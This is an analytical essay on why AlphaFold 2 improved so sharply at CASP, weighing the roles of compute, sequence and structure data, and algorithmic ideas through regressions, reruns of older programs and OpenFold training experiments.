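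AlphaFold 2 didn't meet the Metaculus question's strict definition of a breakthrough either. The question was still open years later, with a forecast of 99%, when it appeared on the page for Metaculus' *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021). Forecasters on that page gave Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company, a 90% chance of winning the 2022 round, but DeepMind did not enter, so the answer was no. The Metaculus record is therefore decent evidence that informed amateurs expected large progress within a decade or so, but weak evidence that anyone foresaw its timing.

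### Target difficulty, sparse data and the two-year cycle

Easier proteins don't explain the jump, though AlQuraishi worried that they might account for part of it. The organisers found that the average difficulty of free modelling targets had barely changed over the three rounds up to 2018, and that the 2020 targets were harder than those of the previous few rounds. Correcting for difficulty would therefore make AlphaFold 2's gain larger. The shifting definition of free modelling can't explain the margin over other teams either, because the second-placed group in 2020 had the same proteins and scored 26 points less.

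A harder problem is that the last two points on the curve both come from one company. Up to 2016, academic groups had the best scores. The 2018 score reflects both the field's own progress and the arrival of a rich newcomer, which, as AlQuraishi remarked, can happen only once. The 2020 score came from a substantially new design, not from a bigger AlphaFold 1. Because the three scores have such different causes, it would be rash to infer a steady rate of progress from them.

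Tracking the runner-up's score avoids some of this. It rose from about 52 in 2018 to about 61 in 2020, or 4.5 points a year, close to the 5 a year that AlQuraishi's figures imply for 2012–2016. At 4.5 points a year, the rest of the field would have needed another 5.8 years, until late 2026, to reach AlphaFold 2's score of 87. This is a rough estimate of how much time AlphaFold 2 saved. It may be too low, because the 2020 runners-up could learn from AlphaFold 1 and because progress might have slowed at higher scores, or too high, if academic groups were about to find the same improvements.

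The last objection is that CASP measures progress only once every two years, so a steady climb can look like a leap. couteiral argues that the breakthrough felt sudden but owed much to a decade of slow progress towards a single idea. The CASP organisers made a similar point in their press release, which credited earlier rounds and other teams as well as DeepMind. DeepMind's internal scores presumably rose in many small steps between rounds.

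If CASP had run every month and AlphaFold 2 had improved evenly, the best score would have risen by about 1.2 points a month, and no single month would have looked like a discontinuity. Outsiders would have had a warning, and the result would have shocked them less. But progress would still have been three times the earlier pace of about 0.4 points a month, and the score would still have risen just as much over the two years, reaching 87 in 2020.

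## What more compute bought

More computing power improved protein structure prediction, but only slightly when the method stayed the same. In one controlled test, ten times as much compute raised an established program's scores by less than one GDT_TS point. Across five systems, scores rose by 6.7 points for each tenfold increase in compute, but those systems also differed in their methods and data. AlphaFold 2's final training run used roughly a hundredth of the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from the same year. The experiments that led to AlphaFold 2's design probably used far more compute than that run, but DeepMind has not published a total.

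### Searching for the lowest-energy shape

Before coevolution methods worked, the usual way to predict a protein's structure without a template was to look for the shape with the lowest energy, because Anfinsen's experiments suggested that a protein settles into its most stable shape. A program could generate many shapes, calculate the energy of each and keep the one with the lowest. It seemed that faster computers would eventually solve the problem.

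Levinthal's count of possible shapes shows why faster computers alone could not have solved structure prediction. His figure of at least 10⁴⁷ shapes for 100 residues corresponds to about three positions per residue. Counting the angles more finely gives far more, and Thompson and colleagues cite another of his estimates, 10³⁰⁰ for a moderate-sized protein. Even with three positions, each extra residue triples the number of shapes to search, so a computer ten times as fast could search the shapes of a protein only about two residues longer in the same time.

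Practical programs cut the search enormously by making changes that lower the energy and concentrating on promising regions instead of trying every shape. But they also need a formula for the energy, and couteiral blames the failure of this approach on both the formulas and the search. The formulas were crude approximations, and the range of shapes was vast and full of false minima, which are wrong folds where every small change raises the energy.

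More compute helps with the search but can't correct the formula. The folded shape is usually more stable than the unfolded chain by only about the energy of a few hydrogen bonds, while the formula adds up thousands of interactions between atoms. Small errors can therefore give a wrong shape the lowest calculated energy, and a more thorough search is then more likely to return that shape.

### Simulating the physics on Anton

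D. E. Shaw Research, a New York company founded by the hedge-fund manager David Shaw, made the most ambitious attempt to overcome these limits with hardware. It built a supercomputer called Anton, with custom chips that did little except simulate the motion of molecules. The simulation calculates the force on every atom, moves each atom slightly, and repeats. One step covers about 2 femtoseconds, so simulating a millisecond takes around 500 billion steps. Each step depends on the one before, so it is hard to speed up the work by adding ordinary computers.

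Anton reached the millisecond scale by 2010. In 2011 the company's researchers reported simulations in which 12 small proteins, of 10 to 80 residues, folded to shapes close to their real structures. This was strong evidence that simulating the physics could work in principle. But the researchers had picked proteins that fold unusually fast, and most CASP targets are longer. A longer chain has more atoms to simulate at each step and usually takes more steps to fold.

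In 2012 the company tested whether the main obstacle was the energy formula or simulation time, which depends on compute. Its researchers simulated 24 proteins from CASP's refinement category, in which predictors start with a roughly correct model and try to improve it. Each simulation covered at least 100 microseconds, more than 100 times longer than earlier refinement attempts, yet most of the models drifted away from the true structure. After comparing these runs with others that began at the true structure, the researchers concluded that the energy formula was the main limit for these proteins.

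Jumper worked at D. E. Shaw Research before he went back to graduate school, where he no longer had access to the company's computers. In the talk that InfoCaptor transcribed, he recalled that he still wanted to work on the same problems, but "I didn't want to just do the same thing with less compute". He turned to statistics and machine learning, looking for ways to learn from data what he no longer had the computing power to simulate.

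### Volunteers' computers

Folding@home and Rosetta@home were cheaper because they used idle time on volunteers' computers. Thompson and colleagues estimate that Folding@home, then run by the Pande laboratory at Stanford, used about 100,000 processors. Rosetta@home, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, used tens of thousands of computers.

Folding@home mainly studied how proteins fold and misfold. Volunteers' computers can't efficiently share the steps of one long simulation, so the project ran thousands of short ones and combined them statistically. In 2010 its researchers used this method to simulate the folding of a 39-residue protein that takes about a millisecond to fold. The result was impressive for the study of folding, but it didn't give CASP predictors a practical way to find the unknown structure of a protein several times as long. The simulations also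 used the same kind of approximate energy formula as Anton's.

Rosetta@home used volunteers' computers to predict protein structures. The Rosetta program builds candidate models from short fragments of known structures, adjusts their atoms to lower the energy, and ranks the results. This work divides up well because each computer can build its own candidates. In the 2006 round of CASP, the Baker laboratory produced a template-free model of a 112-residue protein that was accurate enough to help crystallographers solve the structure from X-ray data. But results like this were rare and mostly came from small proteins. For larger proteins, the volunteers' computers built many more candidates but did not reliably build a good one, and the energy formula could fail to pick out a good one when they did.

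Volunteer computing gave researchers a very large supply of compute well before 2016, while scores on the hardest targets barely improved. Scores might have been even lower without that compute, but the slow improvement is evidence against the idea that the field only needed bigger computers.

### A regression across five systems

The best-known statistical case for compute comes from Thompson and colleagues. They reviewed every publication on the CASP systems from 2006 to 2018, around 200 papers, and found that almost none reported how much computing power they had used. They ended up with five usable systems, including both AlphaFolds. For each, they multiplied the number of processors by the processors' speed and the running time, then fitted a straight line to the scores:

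GDT_TS = 1.11 + 6.69 × log₁₀(compute in billions of operations)

Each tenfold increase in compute is associated with a score 6.7 points higher, and differences in compute account for 87% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.87). The authors conclude that computing power has been a central driver of progress in protein structure prediction, chess, Go, weather forecasting and oil exploration.

A correlation between two rising quantities proves little by itself, so they give several reasons to read this one causally. Engineers in these fields run experiments that show more compute helps. For example, the US weather service can let a one-hour forecast calculation run for two hours and see whether the forecast improves, and such results help it get funding for new machines. The owners of these systems have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them, which they presumably wouldn't have done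 if compute made no difference. Finally, the authors repeated the analysis on the changes from one system to the next, which removes any steady trend that both quantities share. For proteins, the slope was then 7.5 points per tenfold increase in compute.

The spending argument is weak for proteins because the cost analysis excludes protein systems, for which too little cost data was found. Looking at changes from one system to the next doesn't separate the effect of compute from the effect of design either, since AlphaFold 2 had both a new design and more compute than AlphaFold 1.

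The slope is also uncertain because it is fitted to only five systems. The paper's standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 11 points per tenfold increase in compute. Compute did not clearly rise over time among these systems. The paper's estimate is growth of 145% a year, but the uncertainty on that trend is larger than the trend itself.

Some of the data points are also doubtful. The authors had no compute figure for AlphaFold 1, so they estimated it as four times that of ProSPr, an open imitation. They acknowledge that this may leave out AlphaFold's larger training set and any averaging over several networks. They say the scores are for free modelling, but the 92 they give AlphaFold 2 is close to its median for all targets, and its free modelling median was 87. Their earliest score is 65 in 2015, although the best group scored only about 40 on the hardest targets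 in 2016. Correcting these scores wouldn't necessarily weaken their case, because a rise from 40 to 87 over the same range of compute would give a steeper line.

The more basic difficulty is that the slope combines the effect of more compute with the effect of the algorithm changes that came with it. In their conclusion, the authors attribute progress to computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". For AlphaFold 2, those changes include most of what other people call its ideas. A forecaster therefore can't use this regression to estimate what would happen if only compute grew.

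The paper's chess example shows how misleading a high R² can be. Compute accounts for 88% of the variation in chess programs' ratings. But the paper also cites a study that ran a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 personal computer. The program would have played at Garry Kasparov's level several years before IBM's Deep Blue beat him with vastly more hardware. Old programs also play much better on modern machines. Better software and faster hardware both mattered a great deal, and the 88% figure doesn't measure how much each contributed.

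### More compute for the same program

Thompson and colleagues knew that five systems were too few, so they added a second analysis in an appendix. The Rosetta@home group had kept its method fixed and generated more candidate models for each protein. This is much closer to the ideal experiment because only compute changes. However, it varies inference compute, because Rosetta was not training a neural network in these runs.

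The paper reports the results in two incompatible ways. Its text reports that each tenfold increase in compute improves performance by 6% on template-based targets, 8% on the overlap class and 3% on free modelling targets. Its results table gives slopes of 0.006, 0.008 and 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3 GDT_TS points. The figures don't match even if the percentages are relative gains, because a rise of 0.003 from the table's starting score of 0.321 is about 0.9%, not 3%.

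The table's slope of 0.003 is probably right, and the text's 0.03 is probably ten times too high. The free modelling line has a typical error of 0.002 and an R² of 0.77. If the runs covered a thousandfold range of compute, errors of that size would give an R² of about 0.7 with a slope of 0.003, and more than 0.99 with a slope of 0.03.

| Comparison | What changed | GDT_TS points per tenfold compute |
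|---|---|---|
| Five CASP systems | Compute, method and data | 6.7 |
| Changes between those systems | Compute, method and data | 7.5 |
| Rosetta@home, template-based targets | Number of candidate models | 0.6 |
| Rosetta@home, overlap class | Number of candidate models | 0.8 |
| Rosetta@home, free modelling targets | Number of candidate models | 0.3 |

On the table's figures, the slope across systems is 8 to 22 times the slope within Rosetta. At Rosetta's 0.3 points per tenfold increase in compute, raising a free modelling score from 32 to 50, where the overall fold is usually right, would take 60 tenfold increases. That extrapolation isn't meant literally, but it means this version of Rosetta was never going to reach AlphaFold 2's accuracy by generating more models. Even if the text's figure of 3 points is correct, the same rise would take six tenfold increases, or a million times the compute.

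Compute also explains 77% to 97% of the variation in the Rosetta runs. As the authors say, this isn't surprising when nothing else changes. A high R² means only that the points lie close to a line, which need not be steep.

These runs weaken the paper's causal argument for proteins, which rests on controlled experiments by people in the field. The only such experiment in the paper shows an effect about a tenth as large as the regression's. The gap doesn't purely reflect the value of better algorithms and data, since training a network on more compute might have improved predictions more than generating more Rosetta models did. But it is good evidence that compute wasn't the bottleneck for the older search methods.

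### How much compute AlphaFold 2 used

DeepMind didn't publish an operation count for AlphaFold 2, so outsiders estimate it from the hardware. *Estimation*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes the usual method, which is to multiply the number of chips by how long they ran and by their actual speed. Outsiders have to guess the speed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and the share of their maximum speed that they achieve, called utilisation, varies a lot between programs.

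AlphaFold 2 trained for about 11 days on 128 TPU v3 cores. Each chip has two cores and a maximum speed of 123 trillion operations a second. At 40% utilisation:

64 chips × 123 × 10¹² × 950,400 seconds × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10²¹ operations

The organisation's database lists almost exactly this figure for AlphaFold 2, evidently based on much the same assumptions. couteiral's estimate of about 50,000 hours on Nvidia A100 GPUs looks very different at first.

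| Hardware and time | Assumed utilisation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 128 TPU v3 cores, 11 days | 40% | 3.0 × 10²¹ |
| 128 TPU v3 cores, 11 days | 100% | 7.5 × 10²¹ |
| 50,000 A100 hours | 40% | 2.2 × 10²² |
| 50,000 A100 hours | 5% | 2.8 × 10²¹ |

The two hardware estimates agree only if the A100s worked at about 5% of their maximum speed. That is low, but AlphaFold 2 runs inefficiently on GPUs. *ScaleFold* (Zhu, Nowaczynski and colleagues, 2024) measured how an open-source reimplementation spent its training time. Only 24% went on operations limited by arithmetic speed, and 65% on operations limited by memory speed. If the TPUs were similarly inefficient, 3 × 10²¹ is too high as well.

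The 100% row shows the most compute the 11-day run could have used. Thompson and colleagues' figure for AlphaFold 2, 1.2 × 10²² operations, is well above that. They may have counted each core as a whole chip, or used DeepMind's less precise early description of "a few weeks". If they overestimated the other systems to the same degree, the error has little effect on their slope.

GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train, roughly 100 times as many as AlphaFold 2 and 14 times the highest figure in the table. So AlphaFold 2 was far below what a large AI company could afford to train in 2020. Its compute wasn't exceptional for biology either. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that training compute for such models grew by 8 to 10 times a year over about six years, or 64 to 100 times in two years.

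DeepMind trained AlphaFold 1's main network for about five days on eight GPUs, or roughly 10²⁰ operations, so AlphaFold 2 used about 30 times as much compute. On Thompson and colleagues' slope, a thirtyfold increase corresponds to about 10 points, a third of the 29-point gain on free modelling targets. This probably overstates compute's contribution, because the slope includes the benefit of better methods. On the Rosetta slopes, the same increase corresponds to about one point at most.

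A separate result suggests that AlphaFold 2's design needed little of the extra training compute. Ahdritz and colleagues' rebuild reached about 90% of its final accuracy in 3% of the training time. Three per cent of 3 × 10²¹ operations is about 10²⁰, the same as AlphaFold 1's whole training run, so with equal compute the new design would probably have been much more accurate than the old one. This comparison somewhat overstates the new design's advantage, because the rebuild also learned from structures that the finished AlphaFold 2 had predicted, and the 3% doesn't include the compute used to predict them.

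Training AlphaFold 2 took relatively little arithmetic. In the spring of 2020, after a rush of volunteers joined to help with coronavirus research, the Folding@home project reported a combined speed of more than 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that speed, the 3 × 10²¹ operations used to train AlphaFold 2 would take less than an hour. The volunteers' machines couldn't have trained it, because training needs fast connections between chips, but protein simulations had already used far more arithmetic than DeepMind's training run.

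### The cost of each prediction

According to *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said that the company's predictions for the 2020 round took 5 to 40 GPUs for hours to days per protein. AlQuraishi called this "an insane amount" of compute for a system that doesn't simulate physics, and couldn't see what in the design would need it. At 40 GPUs for two days, a single protein would use 1,920 GPU-hours.

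AlQuraishi found much of the answer when DeepMind published its method. In his 2021 blog post *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, he explains that the network trained on protein fragments, mostly up to 256 residues long, but made predictions for whole chains. The compute needed for its most demanding calculations grows with the cube of the length. A chain of 2,048 residues is eight times as long as a 256-residue fragment, so those calculations take 512 times as much compute. DeepMind also ran the network repeatedly for each protein, which raised the compute by about another order of magnitude, though it later found it could do without the repeated runs.

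Training on fragments of proteins reduced the compute AlphaFold 2 needed. AlQuraishi doubts that DeepMind could have trained such a large network on full-length proteins with the chips of the time. He also points to gradient stopping, which saves compute by skipping part of the calculation used to adjust the network. He had expected DeepMind to use its enormous resources to brute-force problems that other groups would have to solve cleverly, but he concluded that "the truth appears to be almost exactly the opposite". Without these savings, the same accuracy might have needed many times the compute, so AlphaFold 2's modest use of compute in training was probably due in part to its algorithmic ideas.

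### From seven days to ten hours

Training has since become much faster. DeepMind spent about seven of its 11 days on initial training and the rest on fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues at Nvidia cut the initial stage to 10 hours on up to 2,080 H100 GPUs. That is 17 times as fast, so a laboratory with enough chips could test a design change overnight instead of in a week.

It is less clear whether the newer run saved money, because that depends on the rental price of each chip. Ten hours on 2,080 GPUs is at most 20,800 GPU-hours, while seven days on 128 TPU cores is about 21,500 core-hours. An H100 is far faster than a TPU v3 core, so the newer run had much more arithmetic available and left much of it unused. The full training, which couteiral estimates at roughly $80,000, was never the main expense.

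Using the extra chips also required new software. AlphaFold 2's training fails if it handles more than 256 proteins at once, which limits how many chips can work side by side. Engineers can get round this by splitting each protein's calculation between several GPUs, but Zhu and colleagues found that existing methods gave a speed-up of only 1.42 times with two GPUs per protein and 1.57 times with four. Eight gave no speed-up. The team sped up training further by removing delays in loading data, merging thousands of tiny operations and rewriting the slowest ones. If DeepMind had had 2,000 extra chips in 2019, it couldn't have shortened a single training run very much, though it could have run more experiments at the same time.

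### The experiments behind the design

DeepMind's computing power probably helped most by letting it run more experiments. Carlos Outeiral argued this in his 2021 essay *AlphaFold 2 is here*. After reading the 60 pages of technical detail that came with the method, he concluded that nobody could have designed such a network without many rounds of trial and error. He asked how much more computing power DeepMind had used than all the other teams in the 2020 round combined, but the answer isn't public.

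Jumper's accounts support Outeiral's guess about trial and error. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026), he says that a researcher whose ideas fail nine times out of ten is "a very successful machine learner". At one stage the network mixed attention layers with convolutions, the standard tool of image recognition. Someone deleted the convolutions without replacing them, and accuracy went up. Removing parts of a network usually makes it worse, so the team could hardly have predicted the improvement without trying it.

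The team also abandoned whole systems. *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction*, the slides for Jumper's Nobel lecture (Jumper, 2024), describes how the team set AlphaFold 1 aside and worked for a time on predicting structures without evolutionary information. This forced it to throw away very carefully tuned software. Around October 2018, it fed AlphaFold 1's predicted distances into a new module that produced the structure directly. This scored about 2 GDT points below the published AlphaFold 1 but suggested that the approach would work, so the team continued and then started again on the evolutionary part. A laboratory with enough compute for only a few training runs would have found it harder to use them on something worse than what it already had.

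In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi credits DeepMind's success first to its people, then to its organisation, though he also says nobody should underestimate its resources. People often cite him for the slightly different view that DeepMind found its ideas because it could try so many so quickly. He calls DeepMind's style "fast and focused". Experienced professionals worked full time on one problem for years, with little administration, and the 2020 abstract describing AlphaFold 2 had 18 joint first authors. University groups lose their students and postdocs every few years and reward individual achievement. Experienced people, an organisation like DeepMind's and compute all increase the number of good experiments a team can run.

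Public figures give a rough idea of what the search might have cost. In the two years between rounds, one machine with 128 TPU cores could have completed about 66 full training runs of 11 days each. DeepMind almost certainly had more than one such machine, and most ideas don't need a full run. If a trial takes 3% of the full training, which was enough for Ahdritz and colleagues' rebuild to reach most of its final accuracy, it lasts about 8 hours and costs around $2,400 at couteiral's prices. A thousand trials would then cost $2.4 million, and about a hundred would have worked at Jumper's success rate.

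This is only an illustration. Chips cost more to rent in 2019, a gain of half a point is hard to see in a short run, and some ideas help only after long training. The real total could easily be ten times higher or several times lower. Ten times higher would be about 10²⁴ operations, three times the compute used to train GPT-3. In that case, research compute could plausibly have been the bottleneck, even though training compute wasn't.

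Jumper and Outeiral disagree about whether universities could have afforded the compute. Jumper says the final training run was within the scope of academic resources. Outeiral wrote in 2021 that 128 TPU cores seemed beyond the wildest dreams of most academic researchers, although friends at Google told him that individual employees there often had access to as much. Both can be right, since a well-funded laboratory could have paid for the final run but not for the hundreds of experiments that came before it. DeepMind also published only the design that worked. AlQuraishi points out that outsiders may never hear about the other approaches, so anyone trying to improve on the result may have to pay to repeat some of the failed experiments.

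After reading the method paper, AlQuraishi estimated that academic groups would have needed at least five or six more years to match AlphaFold 2. He had no doubt that more public investment in computers would have helped them, but he expected universities to find it much harder to build a staff of professional software engineers, who made brute force unnecessary at DeepMind.

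## What more data bought

Growing sequence databases greatly improved protein structure prediction up to about 2016, but growth in data explains little of the jump from 2018 to 2020. One program for predicting contacts between residues got 27% of them right in 2014 and about 44% in 2016, with no change to its method. AlphaFold 2 learned only from experimental structures that were already public when the 2018 round opened. In short training runs, its design came close to its usual accuracy with less than a tenth of those structures.

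### How the two archives grew

couteiral puts the PDB at about 140,000 structures in 2018 and 240,000 in 2026, a little below the archive's own current count. Either way, it grew by 70% to 90% in eight years. Jumper gives a steady rate of about 12,000 new structures a year in the talk that InfoCaptor transcribed. AlQuraishi had drawn the obvious conclusion in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*. Unlike data in other areas of machine learning, new structures weren't arriving at an increasing rate, so "waiting things out will not help".

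The archive's useful growth is even slower, because experimenters often solve the same protein again with a different drug attached or a single residue changed. To test AlphaFold 2 on new proteins, Jumper and colleagues collected structures released between the end of April 2018 and February 2021. At 12,000 a year, about 33,000 structures would have been released in that period. They removed near-duplicates, structures solved by nuclear magnetic resonance and chains of extreme length, which left 10,795. Only 3,144 of those had no relative in the training set with a sequence more than 40% identical to their own.

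Known sequences multiplied much faster than solved structures, from about 50 per structure in 2004 to more than 1,000 in 2021, by Pearce and Zhang's figures. UniProt, the main public catalogue of protein sequences, had passed 250 million entries by the time of Wuyun, Chen and colleagues' review *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* (2024). Metagenomics added far more. Researchers sequence all the DNA in a sample of soil or seawater, without growing the organisms in a laboratory, and work out which proteins it encodes.

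These databases also contain many near-duplicates. BFD, the largest that AlphaFold 2 searched, started from 2.4 billion sequences, most of them from UniProt and soil and marine collections. Its builders grouped them into 345 million clusters of similar sequences, then dropped every cluster with fewer than three members to save computing time, which left 61 million clusters. Predicting a given protein's structure depends on how many distinct relatives it has in the database, and adding a billion sequences from unrelated families does not increase that number.

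### Coevolution needed deep alignments

Coevolution methods need many related sequences, because in a small alignment two positions can easily seem to mutate together by chance. Researchers measure the depth of an alignment in effective sequences, a count that gives near-identical sequences less weight, so that twenty of them count as roughly one.

In 2010 few of CASP's proteins had alignments deep enough for coevolution methods. *Correlated mutations via regularized multinomial regression* describes one such method, which its developers tried on that year's proteins after the round. Only four of the alignments had more than 300 sequences. On two of those four, the method predicted contacts more accurately than any program that had entered. Two proteins are not much evidence, but they suggest that the method's statistics already worked when it had enough data.

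AlQuraishi gives the same explanation for why coevolution barely affected the 2014 results: most free modelling targets had shallow alignments. At about that time, *De Novo Structure Prediction of Globular Proteins Aided by Sequence Variation-Derived Contacts* surveyed Pfam, a catalogue of protein families, and found that only 34% of families had at least 500 sequences. About 42% had at least one known structure, so most families had no template.

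A direct way to test the value of data is to run one method on old and new versions of a database. *Protein interface classification by evolutionary analysis* did this for a related task, deciding whether two proteins that touch in a crystal also touch in a living cell. The method needs at least 10 distinct and fairly close relatives of a protein. It could handle 27% of one test set with the December 2003 release of UniProt and 65% with the 2012 release.

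*Accurate Classification of Biological and non-Biological Interfaces in Protein Crystal Structures* applied a stricter test, the minimum depth for a coevolution program called PSICOV. PSICOV requires at least as many distinct sequence clusters as the protein has residues. In one set of proteins, 78% passed with the 2011 databases and 92% with the 2016 databases.

Both figures measure how many proteins a method could attempt, not its accuracy. The second also shows that many proteins already had enough data in 2011. CASP's hardest targets often didn't, because a protein with no known structure in its family often has few known relatives of any kind.

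### An unchanged program on newer proteins

*Improved protein contact predictions with the MetaPSICOV2 server in CASP12* (Buchan and Jones, 2017) reports the best rerun of an old method on CASP's own proteins. Buchan and Jones's program MetaPSICOV was the best contact predictor of 2014. CASP takes a program's most confident predictions of contacts between residues far apart in the chain, one for every five residues, and scores the percentage that are real. MetaPSICOV scored 27%. In 2016 the same laboratory entered a successor with a larger neural network, which scored about 43% on the hardest targets. This looked like a big advance in method.

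Buchan and Jones then ran the 2014 version on the 2016 proteins. It scored 43.6%, compared with 45.5% for the new version. The new network had added about two points, and almost all of the rest of the improvement came from something else.

They credit both easier targets and more sequences, but their data can't separate the two. The median depth of the alignments hardly changed, from 44 effective sequences in 2014 to 42 in 2016. But only one free modelling target had more than 500 effective sequences in 2014, and at least six did in 2016. Without those six, the new version's precision falls to 35%. Running the 2014 program on the 2014 proteins with the 2016 databases would have isolated the effect of the sequences. Without that test, the 16-point rise is probably an upper limit on what the new sequences contributed.

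The results for individual proteins show how much depth mattered. This table averages the new version's published scores for the 35 hardest targets of 2016:

| Effective sequences in the alignment | Targets | Average contact precision |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 30 | 16 | 21% |
| 30 to 200 | 7 | 41% |
| More than 200 | 12 | 75% |

Proteins with many relatives might also be easier to predict for other reasons, but in one case Buchan and Jones could compare a protein with itself. When the program searched for relatives of the whole chain, it found only 5 effective sequences, and its precision on the first domain was 11%. When it searched with that domain alone, it found 2,673, and precision rose to 72%. The extra sequences were already in the database, so a better way of searching had the same effect as a much larger database. This is another reason the effects of data and ideas are hard to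 separate.

By 2018 the method had become more important. *Analysis of several key factors influencing deep learning-based inter-residue contact prediction* (Wu, Hou and colleagues, 2019) compared several programs on 108 domains from the 2018 round. Given the same alignments, a standard coevolution program scored 43.4% and the paper's deep network scored 62.6%. Using better alignments and treating domains separately raised the network's score to 70.7%.

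| Comparison | What stayed the same | What changed | Contact precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaPSICOV, 2014 and 2016 | Program | Proteins and databases | 27% → 43.6% |
| MetaPSICOV and its successor, 2016 | Proteins and databases | Neural network | 43.6% → 45.5% |
| Coevolution program and deep network, 2018 | Proteins and alignments | Method | 43.4% → 62.6% |
| Deep network, 2018 | Proteins and network | Alignments and handling of domains | 62.6% → 70.7% |

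The 2018 figures include easy targets, so only the changes within a row are comparable. Deep learning added 19 points in 2018, far more than the 2 points a better network added in 2016. Part of the 19-point gain came from solved structures. The network learned from many of them which patterns of coevolution real proteins produce, while the coevolution program uses none.

*Effect of the sequence data deluge on the performance of methods* concludes that larger alignments and better methods together took contact prediction from "just above random" to useful. That seems right for the period up to 2016, and for proteins with few relatives, sequences were probably scarcer than good methods.

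### The same public data in 2018 and 2020

The case that data was the bottleneck is much weaker for the period between 2018 and 2020. Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 on structures released by 30 April 2018, about when that year's round of CASP opened. The competitors AlphaFold 1 beat in 2018 therefore had access to every experimental structure used to train AlphaFold 2. At least 20,000 more structures were added to the archive before the 2020 round, but AlphaFold 2 wasn't trained on any of them.

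AlphaFold 2 could still use newer data when it made its predictions. Its templates came from a May 2020 copy of the PDB, though templates matter little for free modelling targets. Most of its sequence databases dated from 2018 or earlier. The main exception was UniRef90, a version of UniProt with near-duplicates merged, which dated from January 2020. DeepMind didn't report how AlphaFold 2 would have done with an older copy of UniRef90.

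Rival groups could use the same sources. As Jumper put it, "Everyone has the same data." BFD was a custom collection, but its makers released it publicly and several CASP teams used it. Metagenomic sequences were also available to other groups in 2018. Kandathil, Greener and Jones report in *Prediction of interresidue contacts with DeepMetaPSICOV in CASP13* (2019) that they included them in their searches that year.

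The runner-up's score gives a rough limit on how much the newer data could have helped by itself. That score rose about 9 points on the hardest targets, while DeepMind's rose 29. The 9 points include any benefit from newer databases as well as everything academic groups had learned from AlphaFold 1. More data could explain a larger share of DeepMind's gain only if AlphaFold 2 used the new sequences much better than its rivals did, and in that case part of the gain would still be due to the new design.

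### Retraining on fewer structures

If a shortage of known structures had been the bottleneck, AlphaFold 2 should have done much worse when trained on fewer of them. Ahdritz and colleagues tested this with OpenFold, their rebuild of the system. They drew random sets of 1,000 to 17,000 protein chains from the full 132,000 and trained a new network on each. To save computing time, they stopped most runs after about 7,000 steps, by which point accuracy had levelled off. They also left out the self-distillation data, because those structures were predicted by a network trained on the full archive.

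| Training structures | Accuracy (lDDT, 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| About 132,000 chains, trained for 20,000 steps | 0.83 |
| 10,000 chains | 0.81 |
| 1,000 chains | 0.64 |
| AlphaFold 1 in the 2018 round, on different proteins | 0.62 |

Going from 1,000 chains to 10,000 added 0.17, while going from 10,000 to 132,000 added about 0.02, and part of that came from longer training. The PDB now adds more than 10,000 structures a year. At this stage of training, then, the design barely benefited from extra structures, and Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that the PDB's size and diversity hardly limit the design.

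That conclusion is less certain for a fully trained network. OpenFold eventually reaches about 0.90 on the same test proteins, and the short runs don't learn rarer structural details, such as uncommon kinds of helix. A network trained on only 10,000 chains might fall further behind over a full run.

Ahdritz and colleagues also removed whole fold types from the training data, using a standard catalogue that sorts protein domains into 1,385 broad types. This lowered accuracy more than removing proteins at random. A network trained on a tenth of the fold types, about 6,400 chains, did worse than one trained on 5,000 random chains. Yet networks that had seen almost no sheets, or almost no helices, still scored about 0.7 on ordinary proteins. The researchers infer that the network mostly learns local patterns that recur in many proteins, rather than memorising complete folds. This would explain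 why a fairly small archive is enough, as long as it is varied.

### A hundred to one, at one level of accuracy

Jumper's claim that research was worth a hundredfold increase in data rests on this experiment alone. It amounts to an exchange rate between ideas and structures:

exchange rate = structures the old design needs ÷ structures the new design needs

The amounts of training data two networks need can only be compared at the same accuracy. Ahdritz and colleagues put AlphaFold 1's training set at over 100,000 protein chains. Their own network needed 1,000 to reach a similar score, so AlphaFold 1 used about 100 times as much data.

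The weak point is the first number. AlphaFold 1 was trained on over 100,000 chains but may not have needed that many. If it could have scored 0.62 with 10,000, the exchange rate would be 10. Finding out would require retraining AlphaFold 1 on smaller sets, as Ahdritz and colleagues did with the new design. The test also favors OpenFold because its proteins come from newly released structures, which are usually easier to predict than CASP's targets. On the other hand, OpenFold was at a disadvantage because it was trained only briefly and without self-distillation.

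AlphaFold 2's design could match AlphaFold 1's with about a hundredth of the structures, but it doesn't follow that AlphaFold 1's design could have matched AlphaFold 2 with a hundred times as many. That would be about 13 million structures, at a cost of more than a trillion dollars. AlphaFold 1's design might have levelled off long before that, and perhaps no number of structures would have brought it to AlphaFold 2's level of accuracy without the missing ideas.

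The experiment doesn't measure how accuracy depends on the number of sequences, because it left the alignments intact. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that early coevolution methods predicted structures from alignments alone, without learning from any solved structures. It is fairer to say that AlphaFold 2's design needs few solved structures when it has plenty of sequences.

### Turning sequences into training examples

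DeepMind used self-distillation to train on some of those sequences in place of experimental structures. One network predicted their structures from full alignments. DeepMind then trained a second network from scratch, taking three quarters of its examples from the first network's confident predictions and one quarter from the PDB.

The second network could learn from the first network's answers because it had a harder task. It saw only a fragment of each protein and a thinned-out alignment, so it had to get the same structure from less information, which is good practice for predicting proteins with few known relatives. The confidence filter also kept many of the first network's mistakes out of the training data. Ahdritz and colleagues applied a similar filter to individual residues in their rebuild, ignoring any part of a predicted structure where AlphaFold 2's confidence score was low.

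The method still depended on large databases. For the rebuild, Ahdritz and colleagues started with about 15 million alignments and chose about 270,000 that were deep and varied, because the first network needs a good alignment to make a prediction worth learning from. Self-distillation therefore extended what the network had learned about well-documented families, but it couldn't supply reliable structures for families with almost no sequences.

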